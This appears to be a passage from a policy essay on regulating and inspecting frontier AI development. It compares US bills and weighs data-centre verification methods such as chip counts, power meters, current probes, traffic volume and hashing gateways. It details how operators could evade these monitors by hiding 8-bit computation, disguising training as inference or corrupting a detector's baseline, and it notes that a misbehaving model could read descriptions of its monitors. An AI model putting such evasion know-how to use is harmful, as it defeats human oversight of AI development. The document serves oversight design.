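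By December there were three serious bills. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline and then a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

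| Proposal | Who tests models | Main control | Direct limit on self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | Independent testers | State standards; emergency shutdown | Power to cap it |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models; no binding federal standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | None |
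| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal standards; power to block release | Bounds on growth in capability or on inputs; required human oversight |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what is needed for capability gains on installed hardware. Evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, so they would review a model before it starts work on its successor. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require a company to limit how fast capability grows or what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read these powers as enough for CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

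Each kind of limit would have its own measurement problem. A limit on capability growth needs an agreed index and baseline, and with estimates as uncertain as METR's, a company could dispute the result for months. A limit on inputs would work much like a cap on research compute and share its weaknesses. Required oversight might be measured by the share of training-code changes that a human expert reviews. CAISI could count those reviews, but AI has greatly increased the amount of code to review, and people who must approve everything soon approve without reading, so the agency would also have to check a sample of the reviews.

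The bill's worst flaw is its timetable. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, those 18 months would bring three years' worth of progress at the old pace. A short notice duty needs no new laboratory or standard, so Congress could bring it into force much sooner than the testing regime.

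Anthropic's own draft bill looks modest compared with these. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly complain that "extensive" use, "significant" change and "meaningful" oversight are too vague, because a company can't comply with a duty if it can't tell when the duty begins. Kwon and Casper suggest two ways for a law to define internal use more clearly. One is by function, such as whether the company relies on the model's work or lets it reach sensitive infrastructure. The other is by a mechanical measure, such as the total inference compute the model has used inside the company. They note that the functional test aims at the right thing but depends on what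 the company reports, while the mechanical one is easier to verify but may catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

A rough calculation suggests that the mechanical test could work. Suppose a model counts as internally deployed once it has used 100,000 H100-hours of inference. One per cent of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025 would reach that threshold in under nine hours, so wide use would trigger the duty on the first day. A small safety study, such as the 9,000-hour trial with Claude agents, would stay far below the threshold. The threshold would need regular revision as models needed less compute to run, and the law should add a functional test for any model that can start training runs, however little compute it uses.

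Some critics object that the states are overreaching and that developers need a single national rule to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes avoiding such a patchwork as an aim of the original FRONTIER Act. The objection is weak at present for reporting, because California's and New York's provisions on internal use are nearly the same, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for incidents also meets California's 15-day deadline. It is stronger for shutdown orders and caps, since a model switched off in California may also stop working for a hospital in Ohio. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs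 calls the SAFE AI Act a floor that states may build on, and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. Congress could still give one federal office the final decision on shutdowns while leaving states free to demand information.

Reports on internal models could leak to competitors and thieves, as compute logs could. They could also help a misbehaving model if it could read the description of its monitors. Charnock and colleagues add that news of one laboratory's shift toward automated research might push the others to speed up. The usual reply is again to tell regulators more than the public. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about insider threats in a separate confidential annex, and SB 53 already exempts internal-use reports from California's public records law, as Sidley's copy of the bill shows. This protects companies from journalists and competitors, but not from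 a foreign intelligence service that breaks into a state office. A regulator that collects descriptions of every leading laboratory's defences becomes a target, so it should read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, as an embedded assessor can, and keep no copy.

*Oversight will delay useful work.* Mythos Preview could find software flaws for defenders as well as attackers, so every week of testing before use would also have delayed repairs. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to come from the first inventory of internal models, after which companies can reuse evaluations they already run, but they did not measure this cost. Delaney and colleagues would exempt minor changes, such as a bug fix or one new tool, and scale each report's length to the size of the change.

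Requiring a test before internal use would slow research more than requiring a report, because researchers would have to keep using the previous model until the test ended. In a one-week test, they would lose a week of the new model's advantage over the previous one. The greater that advantage, the more they lose by waiting, but the stronger the reason to test. A short test is enough for a model that is only slightly better. A regulator could reduce the disruption by letting a small group use the new model for urgent security repairs during the test, with no access to training code.

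## Inspecting data centres: how many sites matter and what can be seen there

An assessor inside a company can question its researchers and read its logs, but can't be sure that the company has disclosed every chip it uses. Checking this requires visiting data centres, which is practical if a fast takeoff would run at only a handful of sites. That is roughly true for a single laboratory, but an inspector who doesn't know which laboratory will reach a fast takeoff first has to cover many more sites. The company using the chips also often doesn't own them.

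### Five developers, at least a dozen sites

Epoch AI's September median estimates for the five developers with the most compute add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's operational total at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long chips take to go from sale to use. These estimates imply that the five had 38% to 51% of the world's operational compute and that OpenAI had 11% to 15%, close to the rougher shares Epoch AI had estimated in May.

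Those chips fill far more than five buildings. The largest campus that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists for that date is Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, where about 700,000 Trainium2 chips gave Anthropic the equivalent of 470,000 H100s. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, the campus could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days. If every site were that large, OpenAI would have needed four and the five developers together about 13. If the average site held 100,000 H100-equivalents, the five would have needed about 60.

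Some developers' compute is much more concentrated than others'. SpaceXAI had about 90% of its compute at two campuses near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic probably had between 40% and 60% of its compute at Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi, although Epoch AI is less sure that Anthropic was the only user in Mississippi. OpenAI's chips were more spread out.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Who owns the chips | Whom an inspector must approach |
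|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | The cloud company for entry and billing records; OpenAI for what the jobs do |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google | Google for both |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Mainly Amazon and Google, joined by SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026 | The cloud company for entry and billing records; Anthropic for what the jobs do |
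| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta | Meta for both, and a cloud company for any rented chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly SpaceX | SpaceX for both |

Memphis shows how quickly such a table goes out of date. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX also signed a deal to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October, and a smaller deal with the startup Reflection AI. With SpaceX's permission, an inspector could count every chip there, but might need the cooperation of four companies to learn what the chips were doing.

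Inspecting only the chips that an AI laboratory uses today would also miss many that its owner could reassign to it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, of which DeepMind used less than half. Meta used about 800,000 more for tasks such as choosing posts and advertisements. Google could more than double DeepMind's compute without buying a chip, although it would have to abandon cloud customers and much of its other business. Even a partial shift would be large. An inspector therefore needs access to the whole fleet of any company that owns its chips.

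All five developers are also American. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025. That is about a million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Anthropic used. Inspecting those chips would require an agreement with the Chinese government.

### Counting chips and reading the owner's records

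Most chips already running have no feature designed for outside monitoring, so an inspector has to rely on counts, meters and records. In a software-driven takeoff, the most important thing to find out is whether inference serves research or customers. This is also the hardest, because both can involve the same model running on the same chips.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI chips by how ready they are. Physical inspection and cloud companies' records are usable now. An inspector can walk through a building, count the racks and note the chip types, which gives a total to compare with the company's compute-use report.

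An inspector can check the chip count against the electricity supply, but only if they know the chip type. By Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, 100 megawatts of computing equipment could be about 69,000 H100s or about 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, which are equivalent to 121,000 H100s. The chip count and electricity supply don't show what the chips are doing.

Cloud companies already record which customer used which chips and for how long, how the chips were connected, and how much power and bandwidth they used. When a laboratory rents its chips, these records come from a second company, so they are a useful check on the laboratory's own logs. But each provider's records cover only its own chips, and a laboratory can rent from several providers. A provider also may not be neutral if the laboratory is a major customer. SpaceX, for example, earns $15 billion a year from Anthropic at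 the agreed rate.

Software can often tell from such records whether a job is training. Ansari cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though under cooperative conditions. The records separate work by account but not by purpose, so if Anthropic serves its users and runs its research agents from one account, Amazon's bill may not distinguish them. More detailed records would help, but they should go to the inspector rather than to the companies renting out the chips, because Google and SpaceX also compete with Anthropic.

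### What power draw reveals

An outsider can meter a building's power without trusting the operator's software. Unfortunately, power is a poor guide to how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

An operator can change how much energy each operation uses by choosing the data, the number format and the chip's clock speed. On Nvidia A100 chips, 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, and 8-bit operations used as little as 0.51. An operator could do its declared 16-bit work at the low end of the range while the inspector has to allow for the high end. The energy left over would be enough for about two hidden 8-bit operations for each declared one.

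In the theoretical worst case, declared work takes 42% of the chip's capacity and hidden 8-bit work takes the rest. The 8-bit work runs twice as fast, so the hidden operations equal 116% of what the chip could do if it spent all its time on declared work. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as a run with only declared work.

The bound falls to about 6% if the inspector can re-run the declared work and several other conditions hold, including that the hidden work resembles a real AI model. However, re-running is almost no help unless the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of checking that speed is ready to deploy.

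Power measurements are much better at revealing what kind of work a chip is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computation with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen. Training stands out mainly because it regularly pauses to update the model's weights, which changes the current.

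They then tried to disguise training as inference. The most successful disguise mixed ordinary inference with brief updates to a small add-on to the model. The classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time without prior examples of that disguise, and at least 98% with an extra rule for detecting the update. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

A probe on every chip would be impractical at a campus with 700,000 chips, but sampling might work. If 1% of the chips were secretly being used for training, probes on 300 random chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of that 1%. The operator must not know which chips have probes, or it would run the hidden work on other chips.

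A power meter on the whole building would be simpler. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations it caught at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator could hide 73% of five-minute periods by varying the work in each training step. Over a full day the detector still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, and in a small test the disguise increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93%.

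These results come from simulated power data, and the simulation may not resemble a research site. In it, one workload used 90% of the peak AI power while a few small training runs ran in the background. A laboratory might run hundreds of experiments at once, all of them permitted. The detector would pick up their rhythms but couldn't match each rhythm to a run or determine the run's size. Reinforcement learning might not show a steady rhythm if some chips generate attempts while others update the model. The detector can also misclassify bulk inference as training. If a site uses batteries to smooth the power it draws from the grid, a meter on the grid side of the batteries would not show the rhythm.

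### What network traffic reveals

Network traffic gives a rough indication of whether a site is serving customers or doing research. Answers to customers have to leave the building, whereas agents that run experiments on neighbouring chips can keep most of their text inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the formatting around each token, or word fragment, sent to a chatbot user at about 200 bytes. A site streaming 10^12 tokens a day, a tenth of what OpenAI can generate, would send out about 200 terabytes a day in formatting alone.

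If the chips stayed busy with inference while outgoing traffic fell by half, an inspector would have good reason to ask whether the laboratory had moved them to research. Cloud companies already record bandwidth, so this check needs no new equipment. Traffic is only an indicator, because models that reason for longer before answering also send less text per unit of compute, and a laboratory could send meaningless traffic to keep the total up.

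Cankaya and colleagues propose a stronger measure, a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The gateway would hash all data passing through it, producing short codes that would change if anyone altered the data. The company would keep the data and the inspector would get only the hashes. Later, the inspector could pick some hashes and require the company to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would re-run the jobs and check the results. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

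A checker at that facility could in principle see whether a prompt came from a customer or a researcher without showing the prompt to the inspector. The gateway is still only a design, though its developers expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. It would work on existing data centres if someone guarded the site against other ways of sending data out. It would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out unnoticed, but wouldn't stop the work itself. It would also be better at keeping in a large model than an idea, since the description of a new training method might fit in a few kilobytes.

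### Checking work against a declaration

An inspector can ask the operator to declare everything it runs and then look for anything else, rather than trying to recognise forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with a probe on one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. A detector trained only on recordings of that work flagged at least 99.9% of the periods containing hidden training. Run continuously, it caught all 188 test episodes of training mixed into inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

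The weak point is the original recording used to set the detector's alarm level. Adding 90 seconds of training activity to a 28-minute recording was enough to make the detector miss one form of hidden training. The detector raised no alarms that would have revealed the problem, so inspectors would have to watch the recording being made. They would also need to repeat the recording over several days, because a detector set using a short recording from one session flagged 29% of genuine text generation on other days.

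Kimpson used one small model on one chip, whereas a large laboratory would have to declare hundreds of kinds of work, which change constantly. The check also can't detect a change of purpose. If a laboratory declares text generation and then uses the same model to design its successor, the electrical current will still look like text generation.

| Method | Separates training from inference? | Separates research inference from customer service? | Readiness |
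|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | No | No | Works today |
| Cloud company's records | Often, if the operator cooperates | Only if they use separate accounts | Works today |
| Power meter on a building | Yes, for one large run with a steady rhythm | No | Meters exist; the detector has worked only in simulation |
| Current probe on a chip | Yes | No | Worked on one chip |
| Volume of outgoing traffic | No | Roughly | Records exist today |
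| Check against declared work | Flags undeclared training | No | Worked on one chip |
| Gateway with re-running of jobs | Yes | Yes, if the checker may examine the content | Proposal |

Of the methods ready today, only measuring the volume of outgoing traffic gives even a rough idea of how much inference has moved from serving customers to research. Physical inspection is still valuable because it can expose chips missing from a company's report. Finding out what the known chips are used for will usually require the company's logs and people who can question its staff.

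### Installed chips and new chips

Meters, probes and gateways can be fitted to chips already running. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, such devices could report energy use, communication patterns and tampering, but not what the chips were computing. Features built into new chips could in principle prove almost any fact about the computation without revealing the rest.

The difficulty is that a secure way to count operations inside a chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, according to an estimate cited by Ansari. If chipmakers started in January 2027, coverage would be adequate between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The experts consulted by the UN board disagreed even more widely about built-in verification between states. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars,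 and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

Once the features exist, chips that have them could quickly make up most of the world's AI compute. The total stock roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year and every new chip had the features, chips without them would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. But the old chips would still exist, and if efficiency improved sixfold a year, each could do the work of 36 of today's chips after two years. A laboratory that had stopped buying chips would have none with the features.

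There are a few partial exceptions. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, and a software update could adapt them for reporting. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a dishonest operator, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's own software. Software could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to several trusted servers, which would help an inspector find chips that have left a declared site.

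### Smaller clusters that nobody watches

Even perfect inspection of large sites becomes less useful as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers an international agreement that bans training above a compute threshold and moves all large clusters into monitored data centres. The agreement would work only while training a dangerous model requires a large cluster. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and 60-fold a year. If that continued long enough, a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a dangerous model, and no government could monitor all such cards.

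The table shows how quickly this might happen. If training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP at first, 100,000 H100s could do it in 29 days. The table gives the number of H100s that could do it in the same time later.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 | 4.2 years |
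| 6-fold | 17,000 | 2,800 | 460 | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1,700 | 28 | 1 | 13 months |

A developer willing to train for a year instead of 29 days could train on 1,000 chips sooner, after 1.9 years at threefold annual gains, 14 months at sixfold and six months at 60-fold. It could also split the work among several small clusters. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. But some methods help less in smaller runs, so the lower numbers in the table may be too optimistic for the developer.

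Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one portable drive. A company also has no reliable way to prove that it has deleted every copy. Once a model that can automate AI research exists, inspectors would have to watch inference as well as training, possibly on very small clusters. Barnett therefore argues that it is much easier to prevent such a model from being trained than to contain it.

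Barnett also proposes that governments steer small buyers toward renting chips in large data centres instead of owning them, and that they track existing chips. These steps would be a small burden compared with a ban on training. They would slow the spread of hardware, but wouldn't stop better methods from making each untracked chip more useful. Barnett's agreement would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. Governments would find that restriction much harder to verify than a chip count.

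### Do the largest clusters still matter most?

The best reply to Barnett is that a takeoff depends on how many AI researchers and experiments a laboratory can run, not just on whether it can train one capable model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s for research and development in 2025. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s with equally good software could support only about one nine-hundredth as many researchers and experiments. If the cluster could do six times as much each year, it would need almost four years to match what OpenAI's research chips could do at the start, and OpenAI would have advanced by then.

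The leaders' share of the world's compute may also grow. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Barnett also accepts part of the reply, noting that if dangerous abilities require very heavy inference, they may appear only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

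The reply is convincing about where a fast takeoff would probably begin, but it doesn't cover abilities that become dangerous at a fixed level. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because OpenAI has a better model. Developers using a small cluster only have to reach that level, which they can do years after the leader.

A takeoff at a large site could also shorten that delay. In the earlier six-month estimate, the fastest case at the sixfold rate raised efficiency 78-fold. If those methods leaked, a job that had needed 100,000 H100s would need about 1,300. Anyone who stole the finished model would not have to train one. Inspectors at the large sites therefore need to check how well a laboratory protects its methods and weights, as well as how it uses its chips.

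Inspecting the leading developers' sites first makes sense, but a fixed size limit for inspection will become outdated as efficiency improves. If a law covered clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more and efficiency rose sixfold each year, the limit would have to fall to about 1,700 after one year and about 280 after two to cover the same capability. Inspectors couldn't regularly visit all the sites above a limit that low. For smaller clusters, governments would have to depend on sales records and cloud accounts, which is much easier if they start tracking chips before the chips have spread.
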